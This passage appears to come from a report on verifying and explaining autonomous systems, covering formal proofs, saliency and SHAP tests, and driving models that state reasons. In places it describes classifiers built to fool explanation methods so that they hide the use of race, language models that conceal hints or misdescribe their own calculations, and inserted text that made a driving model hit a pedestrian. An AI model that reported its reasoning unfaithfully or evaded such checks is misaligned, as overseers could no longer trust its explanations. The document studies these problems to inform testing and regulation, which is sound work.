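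A formal explanation proves a limited property of a system. "Obstacle and no rain" guarantees braking for all four combinations of the other two inputs, so the explanation of one stop also establishes that the vehicle would brake in three situations that have not occurred. A complete list of minimal explanations for braking would settle the regulator's question. The vehicle meets the requirement exactly when the list contains an entry that uses no inputs other than the obstacle and the high speed. The list for the original rule has two entries, "obstacle and pedestrian" and "obstacle and no rain", and neither qualifies, so the vehicle fails. The extended rule adds the entry "obstacle and high speed", so a vehicle using that rule passes.

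But the certifier can find this out without the list by checking whether an obstacle and high speed are sufficient for braking. That is the requirement itself, and it takes a single check. Compiling the full list is much harder. Each yes/no input can appear in an entry as "yes" or "no", or be absent, so n inputs give 3ⁿ possible entries. That is 81 for the braking rule and about 10³⁷⁴ for a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels. A complete explanation is therefore a very inefficient way to check a requirement that somebody has already written down. It would be more useful for discovering requirements that nobody had thought of, if computing it were feasible.

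### The cost for neural networks

A neural network's inputs are usually numbers rather than yes/no answers, so a program can't try every case even in principle, but it can calculate ranges. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, a small network receives the inputs 0, 1 and 1 and chooses class 2. To test whether the second and third inputs explain the choice, the program fixes them at 1 and lets the first vary from 0 to 1. A neuron that multiplies the three inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results then outputs between 3 and 5. The program carries such ranges through to the network's output, where class 2 scores between 46 and 55 and class 1 between 15 and 22. These ranges do not overlap, so the first input cannot change the choice.

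In a larger network, the calculated ranges tend to include values the network cannot produce. They may then overlap even though the choice never changes, in which case the program cannot establish that the choice is fixed. An exact check avoids this problem but is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Finding a minimal explanation takes roughly one check per input feature.

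Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. When a check on the smaller network fails, the program searches for a counterexample in the original. If it finds none, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

| Images | Checking the full network | Merging neurons first |
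|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Small photographs of common objects (CIFAR-10) | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

Anchors, an older method that relies on random sampling, took about a second or less. But the features it selected guaranteed the output for only 25 per cent of the digits, 3 per cent of the photographs and 17 per cent of the traffic signs. The slow method takes longer because it makes certain that the features it selects guarantee the output.

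Researchers are trying to reduce the computation that proofs require. Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, use approximate ranges for most of the search. On one traffic-sign network, this cut the average time from 185 seconds to about 7. That network was tiny, with two convolutional layers (which scan a picture for patterns) and a layer of 20 neurons, and it distinguished ten types of sign. They also tried a network with five convolutional layers on small photographs, and exact methods ran out of time or memory. The approximate search took about 32 minutes per photograph on a powerful graphics processor, and it could certify fewer than half of the 1,024 pixels as irrelevant. An explanation that contains more than half the picture is unlikely to help a supervisor, and the camera networks in road vehicles are far larger.

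These guarantees are also narrower than those for the braking rule, where D contained all 16 combinations. For image networks, researchers usually limit D to pictures that are almost identical to the original. In the test with small photographs, each colour value could change by only 2 steps on a scale of 255. A proof that the label "pedestrian" stays the same under such changes does not cover a picture of the same junction an hour later, let alone one of another junction.

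The proof also does not show that the label is right. If a network labels steam at an empty junction as a pedestrian, the method could still prove that certain pixels guarantee that label, and the explanation would be formally correct.

### Rule-based agents that engineers can check and question

Engineers have built explanations for systems with explicit rules from the same rules that they verify. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) recommends giving a system's high-level decisions to a rational agent, because the agent can explain its choices and engineers can verify them. Luckcuck and colleagues' nuclear rover uses a program of this kind.

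Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The “why did you do that?” button*, built a prototype that produces the explanations. It uses Gwendolen, a programming language for agents, in which a plan consists of an event that triggers it, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of steps. The original braking rule could become two plans:

- When the lidar reports an obstacle, if the camera sees a pedestrian, brake.
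- When the lidar reports an obstacle, if it is not raining, brake.

As the agent runs, the software records each new belief and goal, each condition that held, each plan the agent selected and each action it took. When a user asks why the vehicle braked, the software works backwards through this record to find the plan that included braking, then the condition and the event that led the agent to select it. By default the answer stops there, but the user can ask for more. In one of Koeman and colleagues' examples, the user can click on a rubble-lifting robot's belief about its position to see where that belief came from. The chain of reasons ends at "start" if the programmer supplied the belief or goal, or at "percept" if a sensor did.

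A model checker works from the same plans and a model of the agent's surroundings, so it does not have to wait for the vehicle to act. For the two braking plans, it would soon find a run in which the lidar reports an obstacle at high speed in the rain, the camera sees no pedestrian, and no plan applies. The engineer could then add a third plan at the end of the list, to brake if the speed is high when the lidar reports an obstacle. With this plan, the check succeeds if all four inputs always arrive together. Gwendolen normally selects the first plan that applies, so the agent uses the new plan only in the case that had failed. It answers questions about the other three stops in the same words as before the repair.

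In a more realistic model, the inputs can arrive at different times, and the checker might find another fault. Suppose the lidar detects an obstacle while the vehicle is moving slowly in the rain. No plan applies, so the agent does nothing. The vehicle then speeds up, but no new event makes the agent reconsider the obstacle. Few people would think to test that sequence, and they wouldn't learn of it from any explanation of a successful stop.

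Because the explanations and the proof use the same plans, an engineer can turn an explanation into a test. Unlike a heat map, the explanation gives her a condition to look up in the program. If "it was not raining" seems an odd reason to brake, she can find that condition and use the model checker to see what happens when it is false.

In this combination, explanation is less mature than verification. Koeman and colleagues showed sample explanations to the developers of a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The developers thought their expert users would find the explanations useful, but nobody had formally evaluated the prototype. It also answered only questions about what the agent had done, so it could not answer "Why did you not brake?", which would reveal the fault in the braking rule. Research on comparisons between actions continues. *Contrastive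 explanations of BDI agents* (2026) includes a questionnaire about a robot that mixes pancake batter by hand and explains that it wants to make pancakes and has no mixer. The questionnaire has versions with a full explanation, a contrastive explanation and no explanation.

### Systems that check whether their certification still applies

A proof about an agent depends on conditions that may change after certification. Sensors wear out, for example, or the operator sends the vehicle somewhere new. Fisher and colleagues want the system itself to detect such changes, and they call this self-certification. A regulator still approves the system, which then checks whether it is within the limits of that approval and acts if it is about to leave them.

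To do this it needs a self model, which describes its components and how each should behave, and a safety model, which records the assumptions and limits in its safety case. Small programs called runtime monitors check what is happening against these models and alert the agent to any violation. In the vehicle certified only for dry weather, a monitor could read the rain sensor. When rain began, the guarantee that the vehicle brakes for every detected obstacle would no longer hold, and the agent could park or call the supervisor. This change could not be detected from explanations of individual stops, since they would be just as correct in the rain.

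Fisher and colleagues illustrate the idea with an unmanned aircraft that must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second:

□ ◇≤1 send(flight status, user)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "within one second". The self model also states that the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can send and receive. When the aircraft's health monitoring detects damage to the antenna, the agent comes to believe that the antenna is not working. In the example, the runtime monitor concludes that the aircraft cannot send, so the aircraft has violated the requirement.

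That conclusion is too strong. If the antenna works only when the aircraft can send and receive, a broken antenna means that the aircraft has lost at least one of these abilities, and it may still be able to send. Fisher and colleagues allow for this in the next step, where the agent assesses the damage and may find that only reception has failed. It can then carry on, look for another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing. The error still matters because the same self model would supply the agent's explanations. The agent could say "I am landing because I cannot send", which would accurately reflect the monitor's conclusion but could be false.

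Fisher and colleagues describe a framework, not a finished system. They expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents and a program cannot easily extract precise limits from them. A hazard missing from the safety case will probably be missing from the monitors too.

### From sensor readings to the road

The repaired braking rule guarantees that the vehicle brakes at high speed whenever its lidar reports an obstacle. A pedestrian needs the vehicle to brake whenever she is in the road, so the maker also has to show that the lidar reports her, which no analysis of the rule can establish.

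The difficulty with learned perception begins with the specification. An engineer can write "if l and s, then brake" in a form a program can check, but she has no such rule for what counts as a pedestrian in an image. Farrell and colleagues conclude that existing specification languages do not adequately describe what a correct perception component should do. They suggest new languages for components that will sometimes be wrong but work reliably with a certain probability, at least on data similar to the training data.

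A probability of this kind can be combined with a proof. Suppose that in tests at high speed, the lidar misses one pedestrian in 10,000. Suppose also that it rains during a fifth of the encounters, and that the camera then misses one in 50 of the pedestrians the lidar has detected. The original vehicle fails to brake when the lidar misses someone, or when it is raining and only the lidar has detected her:

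0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0041

That is about 41 pedestrians in 10,000. The repaired vehicle brakes at high speed whenever the lidar detects someone, so it fails for only one in 10,000. These figures are invented for illustration. The proof rules out the failures that the rule caused, but engineers still have to measure the failure rate of the one remaining sensor. If that rate is very low, they will need many encounters to measure it, as with a fleet's death rate. But they can recheck the rule after every software change without road tests.

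Farrell and colleagues describe a more general version of this approach. Each component has its own assumptions and guarantees, and engineers verify it by whatever method suits it. The guarantees of one component must satisfy the assumptions of the next. Researchers have not yet settled how to combine a proof about one component with test results about another into a single level of confidence.

A system's surroundings also limit what a proof can establish. According to Fisher and colleagues, no finite model can represent the real world accurately, so a model checker can't explore everything that might happen on a road. Engineers can check a simplified model, test the system in many realistic situations, or monitor it while it runs, and they usually need to do all three. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a spacecraft with a robotic arm for capturing debris. Its engineers wrote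 20 requirements and checked the system with both proof and runtime monitors. Some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits when the engineers tried them on a physical test rig.

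## Whether explanations match what the system computed

Nobody can check an explanation of a camera network by reading the network, as they could with the four-input braking rule. The network's maker has to use a separate method to estimate which inputs mattered, or train the system to describe its reasons in words. Either kind of explanation can fail to match what the network computed. Researchers test for this by changing something, such as the network's weights, the picture or the stated reason, and checking whether the explanation and the output respond as they should. Many popular kinds of explanation have done badly in these tests. The tests are useful to regulators, who can require makers to run them.

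### How attribution methods share out the credit

Attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. For a picture, the features are usually pixels and the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP compares the output with the model's average output on other data and divides the difference among the features. Each feature's share is the effect of adding it, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

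Suppose the delivery vehicle computes a braking score from two reports of an obstacle, one from the camera and one from the radar.

| Reports of an obstacle | Braking score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Radar only | 20 |
| Camera only | 50 |
| Both | 90 |

Both sensors report an obstacle, so the score is 90. For simplicity, the comparison is with the case where neither does, which scores 10. The camera's report raises the score by 40 if added first and by 70 if added second, so its share is the average, 55. The radar's report adds 10 or 40, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to 80, the difference between 90 and 10.

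These shares are correct by SHAP's definition, but people easily misread them. Without the radar, the score would have been 50, but an engineer who learns that the radar contributed 25 points may suppose it would have been 65. If the vehicle brakes at 60 or above, the engineer would wrongly conclude that it would have stopped without the radar's report.

### Maps that outline the bird whatever the network has learned

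Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until the networks had lost everything they had learned. A map that explains the trained network should change as the weights are replaced. Maps of the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, stayed the same, as did those from a combination of Guided Backprop and GradCAM. These maps still outlined a junco, a small bird, in a photograph after the network could no longer recognise anything.

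An edge detector, which traces outlines without any training, produced pictures strikingly similar to the saliency maps. This resemblance is probably why the maps are so persuasive. A viewer who sees the bird outlined assumes that the network relied on the bird, when the method may only have found the edges in the photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one. The signs of its values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, changed considerably, but the shape of the zero remained visible. An analyst who looked only at the map could have mistaken it for a genuine explanation.

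Later work qualified these results. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) repeated the weight test on images of two lung conditions, where Guided Backprop passed. Its maps for the randomised network resembled the originals less than two randomly chosen maps usually resemble each other. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports that Yona and Greenfeld showed the outcome depends on the data, so this test alone is not enough to compare methods. A method that passed on images of birds would therefore need testing again on images of road junctions. Passing also doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

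### Hidden features and rival rankings

A company might also deliberately make its explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that could detect these inputs. The classifiers used race for real people and a harmless feature for artificial inputs, so the explanations largely reported the harmless feature. A lender could hide its use of postcodes in the same way.

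Even honest users can get conflicting explanations. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied several popular methods to the same models and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way of choosing between the answers. Methods can disagree and still be correct, because they answer different questions. In the braking example, SHAP gives the radar 25 points, while removing the radar's report lowers the score by 40, and both figures are right. But an organisation that is free to choose its method can choose the one that produces the explanation it prefers to publish.

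### A theorem about what attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the misreading in the braking example is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method gives features shares that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the comparison data. When a model only adds up the separate effects of its features, a linear method gives each feature the share it would have had alone.

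The theorem has two further conditions. The comparison data must include values of the feature well away from its present value, and the model must come from a class rich enough to contain functions built from straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet that condition. Suppose, then, that someone sees only the attribution and has to decide between two accounts of how the output would respond to changes in a feature near its present value. For any rule she might use,

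specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is her chance of accepting the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is her chance of rejecting it when the second account is true. Each is calculated for the model on which her rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit, so she has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

For example, suppose a model's braking score depends only on the distance to an object. The score is 10 at 100 metres, the baseline, and 70 at 20 metres. Completeness requires the attribution at 20 metres to be 60, the difference between the two scores. As the object comes closer, the score might rise to 80 in one network and drop to 40 in another. The attribution at 20 metres is 60 in both, so an engineer cannot use it to tell which network she has.

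This result covers the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on real networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, and people supervising a vehicle don't ask about single pixels.

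The theorem does not apply to linear models, which attributions describe correctly, or to small enough changes in a feature, for which the gradient is reliable. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times with the feature changed. The engineer in the example would enter distances of 18, 19, 21 and 22 metres and read off the scores.

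### What newer work on attributions has changed

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, adds a limit for features that usually occur together. If the camera and the lidar agree in almost every training example, one training run may produce a network that relies mostly on the camera, and the next an equally accurate network that relies mostly on the lidar. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two sensors unranked. A maker who retrains every month should therefore expect the published ranking to change even if the vehicle drives no differently.

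Researchers have also become more exact about how to score an attribution. A common measure, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out in its review of the field, treats the shares as predictions. The tester changes the input, uses the shares to predict how far the output will move, and compares the prediction with what happens:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

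In the braking example, SHAP's shares predict a drop of 25 without the radar's report, 55 without the camera's and 80 without either. The actual drops are 40, 70 and 80. The squared errors are 225, 225 and 0, and their mean, the infidelity, is 150. Shares of 60 for the camera and 30 for the radar would lower it to 100, the minimum for any pair. But if the tester removes only one report at a time, shares of 70 and 40 match the actual drops exactly.

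The best attribution therefore depends on which changes the tester makes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses the wider problem that the published criteria for faithfulness conflict. A claim such as "our explanations are 95 per cent faithful" conveys very little unless it comes with the criterion and the changes used, which also allow another laboratory to repeat the test.

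### Language models that describe their own reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning may not explain the answer if the model would have answered the same way without it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors. The model often needed only a little of its reasoning to reach the same answer, which suggests that it may not have been relying on the rest.

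Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a different test in 2025. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, compared the answers with and without them, and examined the cases where the hint had evidently changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in about 39 per cent. In the rest, the reader saw an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it. These figures cover only two models, both from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to many openly available reasoning models, because earlier studies had each covered at most four. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, meaning that overseers can learn less about its behaviour from its written reasoning.

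Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, which follows a model's internal calculations, gives a clear example of a model describing its own calculation falsely. When asked for 36 + 59, a Claude model used two paths at once. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other determined that the last digit was 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which it had not used. Presumably the model had learned to explain sums from what people write about them, and had learned to do sums separately.

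### Driving models that state a reason

Some recent driving systems are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write text such as "slow down for the pedestrian ahead", and then output the points the vehicle should drive through. If the next version of the delivery vehicle used one, the supervisor would get a reason with every stop. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, cautions that producing a path after some reasoning does not show that the reasoning caused the path.

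If a driving model says it is slowing for a pedestrian, that implies that the stated reason influenced the path and that the pedestrian was a cause of the slowing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested both implications on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. To test whether the words affect the path, they kept the images the same and edited the sentence (for example, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right"), deleted it, or replaced it with full stops. Any edit might disturb the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

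In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text affected the path more than the text's meaning did. On average, deleting or blanking the text moved the path 16 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, and changing the text's meaning moved it 3 per cent as much. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning, but even the most effective change moved its path only 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did.

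Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, a study by Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory, ran a similar test on ORION in a driving simulator. They took a text that the model had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The planned distance shrank at 82 per cent of the steps. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect. Repeating the single word "depicts", which appeared in all of the model's descriptions of that road, shortened the plan at 90 per cent of the steps and by nearly twice as much. The text did affect the planned path, but through some quirk of training that readers could not guess from its meaning.

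Alpamayo 1.5's driving followed the text, as a reader would expect. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it brake, and it travelled 20 metres less in six seconds than it did without the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat such figures as upper limits because the model was trained on real roads, and it may have relied on the text more when given the simulator's unfamiliar images.

### How often the words and the path disagree

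Researchers have also compared the stated reason with the path without changing anything. The table shows these comparisons alongside the effects of editing the text. The figures for AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models, from Manalu and colleagues, show how often the vehicle ended up on the side, left or right, that the text had announced. The figures for ORION, from Nguyen and colleagues, concern speeding up and slowing down.

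| Model | Path agreed with the text | Effect of changing the text's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 cases | Less than half that of deleting the text |
| ORION | 74 to 100 per cent, depending on the scene | Little or none |
| Alpamayo R1 | 59 of 121 cases | Clear for one type of edit, slight for two others |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 cases | Clear for all three types of edit |

The models whose explanations best match their driving are also the ones whose explanations affect it least. AutoVLA probably derives both its explanation and its path from the same images, so the explanation can be accurate without influencing the path. A company that tested only for agreement between the two would rate AutoVLA as highly faithful.

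The low figures for Alpamayo may be partly an artefact of how Manalu and colleagues judged direction, which was by where the path ended relative to the vehicle's starting position. A vehicle that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, had people judge 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 with the road in view, and got a milder result. They first set aside 50 unreliable sentences, most of which described something the pictures did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in fact in the next lane. Of the other 100, the path contradicted 26. That leaves 74 of the 150 outputs, or about half, with a sound reason and a matching path. The share depends on the scenes, which Yu and colleagues chose for variety, and one person did most of the labelling.

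Reliability also varied with the manoeuvre. The reason was sound in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. The explanations would therefore be least reliable for manoeuvres that supervisors might well want explained.

To test whether a model's stated reasons depend on the scene, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object the model had named, along with its shadow and reflections. The new explanations never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre they described. If the delivery company ran this test on the stop at the junction by removing the steam, the explanation might no longer mention a pedestrian even though the vehicle still braked.

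Training for better driving does not reliably improve the explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo models on 200 samples before and after a round of trial-and-error training. The paths often improved even though the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues then trained a model with rewards for reasoning that fits the scene, is coherent and matches the action. It responded better to rare situations, such as a fallen tree across the lane. They concede that a model could pass all these checks and still compute its path in some other way, so consistency "does not certify the underlying computation".

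### Robots that obey their own reasoning

In some systems the stated reasoning has a large effect on what the system does. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that writes a plan before each short series of movements. They corrupted instructions by swapping the objects, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". When the robot planned from the corrupted instruction, its success rate fell by about 86 percentage points. When they kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the plan the robot would have written for the original, the success rate recovered 48 of those points. When they gave the robot the original instruction and corrupted only the plan, the success rate fell by 21 points.

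This helps supervision, because a person can correct the robot by correcting its plan. In an earlier experiment that Trinh and colleagues cite, human corrections to a robot's reasoning raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. However, Trinh and colleagues chose tasks in which only the language determined the goal, so the effect should be smaller when the camera image makes the goal obvious.

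This dependence is also a hazard, because anyone who can write into the plan can misdirect the robot, and so can the model's own mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb in the simulator and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 had always stopped for the pedestrian without the inserted text, but with it, the vehicle hit him in all four trials. It hit him in three of four trials when he was in the middle of the road. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. A regulator who required faithful reasoning but not true reasoning could therefore make a vehicle more dangerous. It would be sensible to pair such a rule with an emergency brake that does not depend on the text.

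Developers can also make a system's actions match its stated plan. The robot system in *Do What You Say* (2025) generates several possible series of movements, simulates the result of each and carries out the one that best matches its written plan. The robot then follows its plans more reliably, including bad ones. This makes the plan a better guide to what the robot will do next, but it does not explain why the robot wrote that plan.

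### When a useful prediction is enough

Defenders of these explanations reply that many users do not need the true cause. A falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it, and a stated reason could help predict bad driving in the same way. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this on Alpamayo R1, a model made by their employer, NVIDIA. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to pictures from 1,996 drives. When the stated reason changed, the path shifted 5.3 times as far on average as when the reason stayed the same. They propose that vehicles monitor the consistency of their reasons while driving.

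The association is strong but hard to use. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared each degraded picture with a clean copy, which a vehicle in real fog would not have. The vehicle would have to add noise to its own pictures and run the model again, and in their set-up each run took 8 to 15 seconds. There would also be false alarms. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted a reason as changed if a single word was different, and darkening the pictures changed 39 per cent of the reasons while adding only five centimetres to the average error of the path.

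Yu and colleagues compare the stated reason with the path, without needing a clean copy. Among the 100 outputs with sound reasons, 27 per cent of the paths that contradicted the reason were unsafe, compared with 3 per cent of those that agreed with it. Their automatic monitor describes the path in relation to the lane, and a language model then judges it. The monitor flagged most of the unsafe contradictions but also raised many false alarms. Some unsafe paths agreed fully with their reasons.

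An explanation that predicts what a system will do, without giving the actual cause, is enough for some purposes but not others. A supervisor deciding whether to halt a vehicle can use any warning that is right often enough, just as he can use a confidence figure. An engineer repairing a fault needs the cause, since a steam cloud and a failing sensor require different fixes. CK, the refused phone customer, was entitled to the principles "actually applied" to her data, so an account that only predicted the lender's decisions would not have been sufficient. Unlike faithful explanations, predictive ones may also match the vehicle's driving in every tested condition and then fail in a new one, and nobody would know in advance which conditions would make them fail.

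Faithfulness does not have to be taken on trust, because experiments on driving models and robots have tested it by intervention, but these tests have limits. A negative result can mislead when either of two causes, such as a clear picture or a true sentence, would have been enough to produce the action. A positive result shows that text can change what the vehicle does, but not that it did so in the stop under investigation.

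### What a regulator could ask for

No regulator can yet require proof that a system's explanations are faithful in general, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. But the European aviation regulator's objective is that explanations be valid, and although it came without a method, existing tests could supply one. The maker of the delivery vehicle would first have to declare whether the sentence on the supervisor's screen is meant to give the cause of a stop or only to warn him. It would then need to report figures for missed dangers and false alarms if the sentence is a warning, or, if it gives a cause, test whether changing that cause changes the vehicle's decision to stop.

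To test a claim about causes, the maker would rerun a sample of recorded stops without the named object, as clause D of the contract for supervisor messages requires, and report how often the vehicle still braked. It would also change the meaning of the sentence and compare the effect with that of a paraphrase, as Manalu and colleagues did. Before that, it should reinsert the original sentence unchanged to check that the editing procedure itself does not alter the path. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, this check produced a difference of exactly zero in all 24 trials. The results should be broken down by manoeuvre, because a good average over long stretches of lane-keeping could hide poor results on lane changes. If 299 randomly chosen stops all passed, that would support a claim that fewer than one in 100 stops carries a false reason.

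Attributions need simpler evidence. The maker should name the method, the comparison data and the changes it used for testing, and report how far the predicted effects differed from the actual ones. It should also disclose whether the ranking stays the same after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* offers a template for this disclosure.

The regulator should choose the test cases itself, draw them from real driving and use the software that is on the road. Slack's classifiers behaved well only when they detected an artificial input, and a maker who knew the test set could train for it. The tests would have to be repeated after each update, since Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share a design but differ markedly in how much the words they generate affect their driving. A maker who cannot supply such results could still show the supervisor the camera picture and sensor readings without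 the explanation.

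## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A supervisor who sees only the camera picture and sensor readings might judge the vehicle's stops as well as one who also gets an explanation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and EASA's operational objectives rest on the assumption that a better-informed person intervenes better, which experiments can test. Even a faithful explanation may not help, because people may ignore it, misread it, or take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent.

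A person who oversees a machine can make two mistakes. He can accept a wrong decision, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject a right one, which they call under-reliance. A simple measure covers both:

discrimination = share of wrong decisions overruled − share of right decisions overruled

Supervisors can be scored by subtracting the share of necessary stops they overrule from the share of needless stops they overrule. A supervisor who overrules 60 of 100 needless stops and 10 of 100 necessary ones scores 0.5. One who approves every stop scores 0, and one who decides by coin toss scores 0 on average. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the system lowers both shares, so it may not improve the score. Asking people whether they trust the system doesn't measure either share.

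### A visible formula and a third bathroom

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 online workers to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a simple pricing formula and a fifth had none. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, and the researchers either displayed or hid it. For ordinary apartments, the four groups with the formula saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

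The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The published test statistics imply a small gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and roughly a third when 750 new participants repeated the task with prices scaled down to a tenth. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments.

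Unreliable explanation methods cannot account for this result, because the display showed exactly how the model calculated each price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was, and two further experiments support this. When 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, the gap disappeared. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and it no longer mattered whether they could see the formula.

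The monitors that EASA wants for unusual inputs could supply such a warning. But the researchers issued it only for apartments that the model badly overpriced. A real monitor would also raise false alarms, and people might learn to ignore it.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Several earlier studies had credited explanations with improving people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with AI advice 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent, so leaving the people out would have produced the most accurate decisions.

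Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 law-school admission questions with an AI that was right 65 per cent of the time. For each task, one group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions.

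On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89 per cent. With an explanation of the answer, it was 88 per cent, which is not significantly different. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions. On book reviews it made them about 5 per cent more accurate, possibly because most people could recognise those errors unaided and learned to be wary.

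Such losses can be missed when accuracy is averaged over all cases. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong about 8, so a gain of one percentage point in users' accuracy on the 42 cancels a loss of about five points on the 8. For a vehicle that is right 99 times in 100, the same gain would cancel a loss of 99 points. Users' overall accuracy therefore becomes a worse measure of whether they catch a system's errors as the system becomes more reliable.

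Participants liked the explanations more than their own accuracy justified. For beer reviews, a person wrote the most popular explanations and included a counterargument whenever the AI's confidence was low. Of the participants who saw these, 70 per cent rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

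The arguments given with the law questions are the most similar to the explanations that language models now write. They were brief and fluent, and supported wrong answers as readily as right ones. A person wrote them, so the result may not apply to explanations written by models, but a model that can argue well for any answer poses the same problem for its reader.

### When checking becomes cheaper

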